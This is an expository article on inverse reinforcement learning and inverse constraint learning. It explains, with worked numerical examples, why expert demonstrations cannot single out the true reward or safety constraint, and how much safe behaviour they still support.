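# Recovering the true constraint or learning one that yields safe, effective behaviour: the trade-off in inverse reinforcement and constraint learning

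## What do inverse reinforcement learning and inverse constraint learning try to find?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. Demonstrating a task is much easier, so *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them.

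Safety rules raise the same difficulty. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot in a kitchen. The robot should not break the plates, whether its owner wants toast or clean dishes, but the owner could easily forget to say so because any human helper would already know. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer an unstated rule like this from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. Much of the literature calls the same problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

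In both fields, a learner can try to recover the true reward or constraint, or only find behaviour that is about as rewarding and as safe as the expert's. These two aims require very different amounts of information.

### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its *dynamics* give the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$ for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the kitchen robot, a state might record the position of the arm and of every plate, an action might be a motor command, and the dynamics would include the chance that a wet plate slips.

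A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards it collects, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. (Kim and colleagues add up rewards over a fixed number of steps instead. The ideas carry over.)

It often helps to forget the order of events and count how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The *occupancy measure* does this:

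$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,q_t(s,a),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t,$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and so do the entries of $d_\pi$. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) connects the formula to episodes of random length. Suppose that the process stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$; then $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that it stops just as the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any function $f$ of states and actions, write

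$$J(\pi,f)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

When $f=r$, this is the policy's expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. It is linear in the occupancy measure, which is the main reason for introducing occupancy measures.

An arbitrary table of visit frequencies will not do, since an agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there. A valid table has to satisfy one *flow equation* for each state $s$:

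$$m(s) = \gamma\,k(s) + (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s),\qquad k(s)=\sum_{x,u} d(x,u)\,P(s\mid x,u).$$

Here $m(s)$ is the total weight on state $s$, summed over all actions, and $\rho_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The term $k(s)$ is the weight that flows into $s$, summed over every state $x$ (including $s$ itself) and action $u$. The weight on a state therefore comes partly from arriving there and partly from starting there, much like traffic in a road network. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how travellers choose routes, describes this as flow conservation with source terms.

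*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with two states. The agent can stay in the left state or move to the right one, which it can never leave. Suppose it starts on the left, stays there with probability one half at each step, and has $\gamma = 0.9$. The weight $x$ on the left state then satisfies $x = 0.1 + 0.9\cdot 0.5\cdot x$, so $x = 2/11$, or about 0.18. The weight on the right state is the remaining 0.82.

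Conversely, any non-negative table that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, which can be recovered by division: $\pi(a\mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. In a state that the policy never visits, the division is undefined and any choice of action is consistent with the table. Apart from unvisited states, then, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a point in a region with flat sides, and finding the most rewarding policy means going as far as possible in the direction of the reward. Abbeel and Ng point out that an agent that flips a coin once at the start to choose which of two policies to follow has, in expectation, the average of their visit counts.

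### Costs, limits and penalties

A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $b$. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le b.$$

The cost and the limit together are the constraint, and the policies that satisfy it form the *safe set*. Expected cost, like expected reward, is linear in the occupancy measure, so a constraint keeps only the policies whose occupancy measures lie on one side of a hyperplane.

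*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, so the agent may never do anything costly. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals only with this case, in which the constraint reduces to a list of forbidden state-action pairs. A soft constraint has a higher limit and bounds only the average cost, so a policy may incur large costs on some occasions if it incurs small ones on others. For example, a limit on the expected number of broken plates still allows some to break, and whether that counts as safe depends on the application.

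The smallest useful example has one state and three actions, with true costs 0, 0.4 and 1 and a limit of 0.25. With a single state there is nowhere to travel, so the occupancy measure is the policy itself, three probabilities $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ that sum to 1. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-state problem with two actions in the same way.) A policy is safe if

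$$0.4\,p_2 + p_3 \le 0.25.$$

The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always the first action", "always the second" and "always the third". Their costs are 0, 0.4 and 1, so only the first corner is within the safety limit of 0.25. On the edge between the first and third corners, the cost is $p_3$, which reaches the limit at $(0.75, 0, 0.25)$. On the edge between the first and second corners, the cost is $0.4\,p_2$, which reaches the limit at $p_2 = 0.25/0.4 = 0.625$, the policy $(0.375, 0.625, 0)$. Because cost is linear, the boundary between these two points is a straight line. The safe set is therefore the triangle with corners $(1,0,0)$, $(0.75,0,0.25)$ and $(0.375,0.625,0)$, which covers about 16% of the full triangle's area.

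Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for the third action and nothing for the others. An agent would always take the third action without the constraint, but the best safe policy is $(0.75,0,0.25)$, which earns 0.25 and uses up the whole limit. The best safe policy has to randomise because the only safe deterministic policy is to always take the first action, which earns nothing.

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. A *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$ serves as an exchange rate between cost and reward, and the problem becomes

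$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi,r)-\lambda\,\bigl(J(\pi,c)-b\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Kim and colleagues find a good policy for the current penalty, raise $\lambda$ if the policy's cost exceeds the limit, lower it if the cost is below the limit, and repeat.

In the three-action example, the right multiplier is 1. The penalised rewards are then 0, −0.4 and 0, so the first and third actions tie. The best safe policy is therefore optimal for the penalised reward, but so is always taking the third action, whose cost is four times the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns that a penalised problem can have many solutions besides the one that respects the constraint.

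Averaging the policies over the rounds of the procedure solves this problem. When $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, the agent takes the third action and exceeds the limit by 0.75, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is slightly above 1, the agent takes the first action and stays 0.25 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls. $\lambda$ stays near 1 only if the agent takes the first action in three rounds for every round of the third, which makes the average policy $(0.75,0,0.25)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe another solution, which is to add a strictly convex regularisation term to the objective, such as a small bonus for random behaviour. The optimum is then unique, and the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution.

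The right multiplier depends on the task as well as the constraint. If the reward for the third action doubles to 2, the multiplier must also double, even though the cost function and the limit have not changed. An agent that kept the old penalty of 1 would take the third action every time.

### The two inverse problems

So far, the rewards and constraints have been given and the behaviour has had to be found. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem. The learner knows the states, actions and dynamics, observes an expert, and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from someone who has it and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Later work often relies on weaker assumptions about the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert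 is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a version in which the expert also obeys a constraint, but the learner already knows the constraint and has to find only the reward.

In inverse constraint learning, the learner knows the reward and tries to find the cost function, and in some versions the cost limit too. It learns from demonstrations by an expert who is safe but doesn't always earn as much reward as a safe policy could. Kim and colleagues compare the expert with a policy that only maximises reward. If the expert passed up an action that would have earned more, that action is probably forbidden, though this isn't certain because many different constraints can fit the same expert's behaviour.

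The field makes the strong assumption that the reward is known because, as Liu and colleagues explain, different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations when both are unknown. For example, somebody who walks around a courtyard may dislike it or may have orders to stay out of it.

A penalty can reproduce an expert's behaviour as well as a constraint can, but the two can lead to different choices when rewards change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a route-planning example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state. The second shortest earns 9 and avoids that state, and the expert always takes it. A learner could infer that the state is forbidden or that entering it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. Either inference reproduces the expert's choice. If the reward for the longer path then drops to 8, a learner with the constraint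 still takes that path, but a learner with the penalty goes through the state, because 10 minus 1.5 is 8.5. Learning the constraint is better only if the state really was forbidden. If the expert merely disliked it, learning the penalty is better, and the original demonstrations cannot show which was the case.

### Three targets

*Recovery* means inferring the true reward or constraint, up to changes that never alter behaviour. In the three-action example, doubling both the limit and every cost is not an error, because the safe triangle stays the same. Estimating the second action's cost as 0.8 while the limit stays at 0.25 would be an error, since it shrinks the triangle.

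A designer might want to recover the true reward or constraint to understand the expert, as Ng and Russell did with natural systems, or to reuse what the learner has found. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A fully recovered constraint would likewise let an agent plan safely for any later task in the same environment. But Kim and colleagues call recovery "a red herring on realistic problems", because it requires the right cost everywhere, including in places where no sensible agent would go.

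*Safe performance on the demonstrated task* is more modest. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $c^*$ for the true cost. The learner needs a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,c^*)\le J(\pi_E,c^*)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r),$$

perhaps with a small error allowed in each. The true cost appears in the condition, yet the learner never has to know it. This is enough for a designer who wants a machine to take over one fixed job from a person, under the conditions in which the person did it. Abbeel and Ng had already proved something similar for rewards: their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, and its policy still performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward.

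*Safe performance on new tasks* lies between the two. The dynamics and constraint stay the same while the reward changes, as when the kitchen robot has seen people make toast and clear the table and must now load the dishwasher. Kim and colleagues assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and they require safety and reward close to the expert's on average over that distribution. This is weaker than a guarantee for every task, so a designer who fears one disastrous task may want more. But it matches how people would use a general-purpose robot, and the learner does not need to know how unsafe an action is if no task makes it attractive.

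The three-action example shows how much the last two targets can differ. On the task that rewards the third action, an expert who follows the best safe policy takes the first action three times in four and the third action otherwise. Copying those frequencies is enough for safe performance on that task. But if the next task rewards the second action, the learner has to know that it may take that action up to five times in eight, even though it has never seen the expert take it.

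## Why can demonstrations not single out the true reward?

Even with unlimited demonstrations, a learner cannot tell exactly which reward an expert is pursuing, because many different rewards make the expert's policy optimal. This is true even if the learner knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor perfectly. These rewards form the *candidate set*, which Ng and Russell characterised in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Some candidates differ from the true reward in ways that never change which behaviour is optimal, while others lead to the same behaviour only as long as the task and environment stay the same.

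### The zero reward, scaling and shifts

The candidate rewards always include one that is zero everywhere. Every policy is equally good under that reward, so the expert's policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell dealt with this by turning the search into an optimisation problem. Their learner picks a reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

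This excludes the zero reward, but the expert's actual reward need not be the one with the widest margin. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list many later rules for picking a single candidate and note that none of them guarantees finding the true reward. (A learner can also decline to pick and plan for the whole candidate set.)

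*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another trivial candidate, a reward that is positive for the action the expert takes in each state and zero for any other action. For example, a learner who watched a cook could explain everything the cook did with a reward for each hand movement and none for the meal.

Scaling or shifting the reward causes less trouble. Doubling a reward doubles the value of every policy, and adding a constant raises every policy's value by the same amount. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so a designer doesn't need to know the scale or the constant.

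### Potential shaping

A subtler change moves reward around in time. Choose any function $\eta$ of the states, called a *potential*, and replace $r$ with

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s').$$

The agent receives the potential of the state it is in and pays the discounted expected potential of the next one. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this *potential shaping* never changes which policies are optimal. The flow equations give a short proof. For any policy $\pi$,

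$$J(\pi,r')-J(\pi,r)=\sum_s \eta(s)\,\bigl[m(s)-\gamma\,k(s)\bigr]=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho_0(s)\,\eta(s).$$

The middle expression groups the terms that multiply $\eta(s)$. For any policy, $\eta(s)$ is added in proportion to $m(s)$, the weight on the state, and subtracted in proportion to $\gamma k(s)$, the discounted weight that flows into it. By the flow equation, $m(s) - \gamma k(s) = (1-\gamma)\rho_0(s)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount. Shifting a reward by a constant is the special case in which $\eta$ is the same in every state.

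In the earlier two-state example, the agent can stay on the left or move to the right for good, and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose the left state has a potential of 0 and the right state a potential of 10. The reward for staying on the left is then unchanged, the reward for moving falls by 9, and the reward for each later step on the right rises by 10 − 9 = 1. At the moment of moving, those later increases are worth $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$, which offsets the fall. The total discounted change is therefore zero whether the agent moves at once, after ten steps or never, so a learner who watches the agent cannot tell whether the reward was changed.

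Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the way an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Behaviour depends only on this sum, so a change in the value of later states can cancel a change in the immediate reward and leave the demonstrations the same. The cancellation relies on the particular dynamics and discount factor, so a reward shaped in this way can produce the wrong behaviour when these change.

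### Actions the expert never takes

An expert who simply maximises reward can take the same action every time it is in a given state. Any rewards for the other actions would then explain its choice, as long as they are low enough. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose true rewards are 0 and 2, and the expert always takes the second. Rewards of 1.9 and 2 would explain this, and so would −100 and 2. The learner therefore cannot distinguish an action that is slightly worse from one that is disastrous, which is a serious problem for safety.

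Researchers often narrow the gap by assuming that the expert is *entropy-regularised*. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The expert maximises its reward plus $\beta$ times this entropy, for some positive $\beta$, and the best policy is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\beta\bigr)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(Q(s,a')/\beta\bigr)},$$

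where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. The formula is a common model of noisy human choice, in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. It gives every action some probability, and the frequencies carry information. With $\beta=1$ and rewards of 0 and 2, the expert takes the second action about 88% of the time, or $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as often as the first. A learner can take the logarithm of that ratio and find the gap of 2.

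Cao and colleagues proved how much this reveals when there are many states. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, and for any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The terms in $v$ have the same form as potential shaping, so the expert's policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$. If the learner knows $\beta$, the scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous. If it doesn't, doubling both $\beta$ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

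The simplest choice is $v=0$, which makes the reward $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An agent that considered only its next action would behave like the expert under this reward. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods tacitly make the equivalent assumption that the expert is short-sighted.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identification up to potential shaping beyond finite tables to general spaces, which may include continuous positions and steering angles. They assume a fixed number of steps and no safety constraint, and let the reward vary from step to step. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to state-action pairs that the expert has zero probability of reaching. The second exception is partly a technicality, since a driver has zero probability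 of choosing a steering angle of exactly 3 degrees. But it also covers whole regions that are inaccessible from the starting states. Their proof uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. The potential-shaping term gives every action an advantage of zero under every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice between actions.

### What an active safety constraint hides

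Demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert no longer identify the reward up to potential shaping if a safety constraint holds the expert back. In their earlier paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a constraint to the example with two actions and rewards of 0 and 2. The first action now has a cost of 0 and the second a cost of 1, with a limit of 0.75. Without the constraint, the expert would take the second action 88% of the time. With it, the expert takes that action 75% of the time, the most the limit allows.

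The second action is now three times as frequent as the first. A learner who overlooks the constraint will infer a gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ between the rewards, when the true gap is 2. A learner who knows the cost and the limit can avoid this mistake but still cannot determine the gap. An expert with a gap of 1.10 would choose these frequencies without the constraint, and the constraint would hold any expert with a larger gap to the same frequencies. The learner can therefore conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10. The penalty from the Lagrange multiplier equals the gap minus 1.10, so it is 0.90 if the gap is 2 and 8.90 if the gap is 10.

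Their Theorem 4.5 describes the candidate set in general. Write $d$ for the expert's occupancy measure and $f$ for the regularisation term that the expert subtracts from its reward. For an entropy-regularised expert, $f$ is $-\beta$ times the average entropy. Under a mild technical condition, the expert is optimal for a reward $r$ exactly when

$$r=g+u+\sum_i\xi_i\,c_i-e.$$

- $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $d$, or any subgradient if $f$ has a kink there. For an entropy-regularised expert, $g(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For an expert without regularisation, $g=0$.
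- $u$ is any potential-shaping term.
- The sum runs over the *active* constraints, those whose limits the expert exactly reaches. Each $c_i$ is a cost function and each $\xi_i$ is any non-negative number. Raising $\xi_i$ makes costly actions more rewarding, but the constraint stops the expert from taking them more often.
- $e$ is any non-negative function that is zero on every state-action pair the expert visits. It lowers the reward for pairs the expert never visits.

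In the two-action example, $g$ is about (−1.39, −0.29). Adding 1.39 to both entries, which is potential shaping in a problem with one state, gives (0, 1.10). Then adding 0.90 times the cost function (0, 1) gives the true reward, (0, 2). The term $e$ is zero because the expert takes each action some of the time.

Other kinds of regularisation can reintroduce $e$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove the constraint and replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. The expert then always takes the second action, and any reward gap of at least 1 is consistent with its behaviour. Identification up to potential shaping therefore depends on a specific model of the expert's noise. It requires a regularisation term that, like entropy, becomes infinitely steep as an action's probability approaches zero.

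The same formula explains the ambiguities that arise when the expert has no regularisation. Since $g=0$, every term can be zero, which gives the zero reward. Doubling all the terms doubles the reward, so the reward can again be scaled. The formula also shows what a learner could infer in the earlier three-action example, with costs of 0, 0.4 and 1, where the expert never takes the second action. If the rewards of the first and third actions are fixed at 0 and 1, the multiplier is 1, as before, and the reward of the second action must be $0.4-e$ for some $e \ge 0$. That reward could be 0.4, which gives the second action the same reward per unit of cost as the third, or it could be −1,000.

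### Watching several experts

Demonstrations from different experts can help narrow down the reward if the experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics or with different discount factors. Each expert leaves its own potential-shaping ambiguity, and the learner can discard any reward that fails to explain all of them. In the earlier example, the possible entrance fee of 9 and income of 1 per step cancel for an expert with $\gamma=0.9$. For a less patient expert with $\gamma=0.5$, the future income is worth only $0.5/(1-0.5)=1$ on entry. If the fee and the income are real, the less patient expert will tend to stay on the left, and the learner can detect them from that behaviour.

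Cao and colleagues proved that two entropy-regularised experts can identify the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when the environments do not differ enough. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, by more than a constant, both experts behave as before, so the learner cannot rule out the altered reward.

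Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $n$ be the number of states. The learner places the matrices

$$\bigl[\,I-\gamma_1T^1_a\quad I-\gamma_2T^2_a\,\bigr]$$

for all the actions on top of one another. The columns correspond to the $2n$ unknown potentials, $n$ for each environment. Each row requires the two changes to the reward to agree for one state and action. The experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the whole matrix has rank $2n-1$, which leaves the constant as the only freedom.

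If the dynamics are the same and only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. Rolland and colleagues subtract the transition matrix of each other action from that of a reference action, stack the differences and check that the result has rank $n-1$, which requires actions to lead to sufficiently different states. In the two-state example, staying and moving lead to different states from the left and to the same state from the right, so the rank is 1, as required for $n=2$, and two discount factors are enough.

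A single expert with a deadline can sometimes reveal as much about the reward as two experts, because it behaves differently with ten steps left than with one. For this case, Cao and colleagues assume that the reward does not change over time and that the learner knows any extra reward given at the end. Suppose also that actions are deterministic and that the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps. Observing its behaviour over $d+1$ steps is then enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

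These theorems assume that the learner has the exact policies and dynamics. In practice it has to estimate them, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues similarly note that the solution is unstable if the equations the learner has to solve are poorly conditioned. Two nearly identical kitchens could therefore pass the test in theory, even though a learner could infer very little about the reward from a finite number of demonstrations in them.

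Rolland and colleagues consider *exogenous variables*, such as the weather or the stock market, which evolve independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If the state contains such a variable, demonstrations from experts in any number of environments cannot identify the reward, even up to a constant. Suppose a farmer enjoys sunshine, apart from its effect on the crops. No farming decision changes the weather, so every policy yields the same enjoyment. A farmer who hates sunshine would therefore behave in the same way, and moving both farmers to a different climate would not reveal the difference between them. The missing information is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the weather it experiences, but it would matter if the agent could choose where to live.

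A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a similar rank test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance from the kerb, so the learner has to find one weight per feature instead of one number for every state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that features can even remove the ambiguity that an active constraint adds. One entropy-regularised expert identifies the reward exactly if no nonzero combination of the features equals a mixture of potential shaping and safety costs. But the true reward has to be a combination of the features. If no combination explains the expert's behaviour, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method returns the one under which the expert is least suboptimal, which may be far from the true reward.

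### Experts who make mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the expert maximises the reward, either exactly or with a known amount of noise. People also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it has to discover those mistakes as well. They model a person as a pair consisting of a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The learner sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$ and tries to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

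Without further assumptions, any reward $R$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. More demonstrations don't help, because the learner already knows the policy, and watching the person in more environments may not help either. The potential loss is large. Drawing on earlier work on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner's agent might follow, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

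The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which tells the learner to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can produce $\pi$, so a program for the pair is at most slightly shorter than a program for $\pi$ alone. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn $\pi$ into each of these pairs:

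- a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. The same reasoning applies to reversed preferences. If $(p,R)$ explains the behaviour, so does the opposite reward, $-R$, paired with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before acting on it. The two explanations differ in length by little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish a person who is trying to help from one who is trying to do harm but always does the opposite.

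Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

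Critics reply that the same argument would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the world by combining laws with initial conditions, but a degenerate "law" could ignore the initial conditions and list everything that happens. Simplicity still seems to work in physics, because the shortest way to produce that list is to start from the real laws. Likewise, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain the person's actual planner and reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, since a program would have to compute the policy from the true pair first.

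This is a good objection to the conjecture, which is the least secure part of the argument. Its success depends on whether people have anything like a reward in their heads. If they don't, the simplest program that predicts their behaviour may contain no planner or reward, and choosing the simplest program will not recover the pair that a designer wants. Even if they do, the true pair might be only a few instructions shorter than its rivals, and a different programming language could make one of the rivals shorter.

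People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. They argue that people can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they cannot learn from observation alone. Inverse constraint learning needs such an assumption even though the learner knows the reward. An expert who always takes the long way round may be obeying a rule or may never have noticed the shortcut. The learner can infer a constraint only by assuming that the expert is competent enough to have taken the shortcut if it were allowed.

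## Why does one safe expert leave the constraint undetermined?

Inverse constraint learning assumes that when a competent expert passes up reward, a safety constraint is probably the reason. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this inference to hard constraints. For each demonstration, the learner samples other trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the known dynamics and earn more reward. If the expert's trajectory was the best safe one, each of these alternatives must break the unknown constraint somewhere, so the learner gets examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone having to carry them out.

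*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds on this idea but drops the assumption that the learner knows the dynamics. Its method fits a local model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, then uses that model to generate variations of them with higher reward, which serve as synthetic unsafe data.

When Chou and colleagues used human drivers in a simulator, they allowed for human error by treating a path as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% shorter than the human's. Below that threshold, the probability that the path was unsafe fell steadily to zero as the difference in length shrank.

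### Where the demonstrations carry no information

Even a perfect expert's demonstrations don't show whether behaviour that wouldn't have increased the reward is forbidden. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. Comparing the expert with a reward-seeking agent helps if that agent would visit those states, but often it wouldn't. Neither a person making toast nor a robot rewarded only for making it has a reason to open the cupboard where the glasses are. Demonstrations of toast-making are therefore equally consistent with a rule against touching the glasses and with no such rule.

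The three-action example shows how much this leaves open. Call the task that rewards only the third action *task A*. Its reward is (0, 0, 1), and the expert plays (0.75, 0, 0.25). The learner can set the first action's cost to 0 and the third's to 1, because shifting or rescaling all the costs together with the limit does not change the safe set. The limit must then be 0.25, since a higher one would have let the expert take the third action more often. Only the second action's cost, $x$, is still unknown. A policy is safe if

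$$x\,p_2+p_3\le 0.25.$$

If $x\ge 0$, no safe policy can take the third action more than a quarter of the time, so the expert's policy is optimal. If $x$ were negative, the second action would offset some of the third action's cost. With $x=-0.5$, for example, an expert could take each of these actions half the time, stay exactly at the limit and get a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The expert's choice therefore rules out negative values, but it is consistent with every $x\ge 0$, including the true value of 0.4.

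These candidates match on task A but differ on almost everything else. The table shows what would happen if a learner assumed a given $x$ and then faced a task that rewards only the second action.

| Assumed cost of the second action | Share of all policies that count as safe | How often the learner takes the second action in the new task | True cost of doing so (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | always | 0.40 |
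| 0.4 (correct) | 16% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6% | 25% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.01 |

An estimate that is too low leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too high gives up reward unnecessarily. Watching the same expert repeat task A would not help, because the calculation already assumes the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

Task A reveals the relative costs of the first and third actions because its expert is a *saturating expert*, which uses up the whole limit and would earn more reward without the constraint. Other tasks reveal even less, much as a driver in a traffic jam gives no evidence about the speed limit. If a task rewards only the first action, which has no cost, the expert always takes it, as an agent with no constraint would. Any constraint that permits the first action is therefore a candidate.

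In terms of the Lagrange multiplier, an optimal expert satisfies

$$\lambda\,\bigl(J(\pi_E,c)-b\bigr)=0.$$

If the expert stays below the limit, the multiplier is zero and the cost function disappears from the conditions for optimality. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this condition at each time step. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result, that either the expert's expected cost equals the limit or no action the expert avoids would have earned more reward. A learner that sees the expert avoid a higher-reward action can therefore conclude that the expert reached the limit. If the learner sees no such choice, the avoided actions give it no evidence that a constraint exists.

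### How much of an unsafe region can be proved unsafe

A rejected trajectory is also vague evidence, because it shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the learner has to know that all the other states on the trajectory are safe.

Chou and colleagues derive a general limit from this. Suppose the agent moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. If only one state on a trajectory could be unsafe, its neighbours on the trajectory are safe, so it lies within one step of a safe state. A learner with only safe demonstrations can therefore prove at most that the outermost layer of the unsafe region, of thickness $\Delta x$, is unsafe. If a robot moves 10 centimetres per step around a pond 5 metres wide, its learner can prove at most that the outer 10 centimetres are unsafe. In continuous time, where steps become arbitrarily small, the learner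 can prove at most that the boundary is unsafe.

Not knowing the interior is often harmless, because an agent that moves in equally short steps cannot reach it without first entering the outer layer. A learner that knew the whole layer could therefore keep the agent out. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on what demonstrations can reveal, and they may reveal much less. If the task is to take the shortest path, a straight stretch of the expert's route has no shorter alternative, so the learner gets no unsafe examples from it. Chou and colleagues found that this kept their method from proving much about the long straight edges of an obstacle. Restrictive dynamics also leave the learner fewer alternatives to compare with the demonstration.

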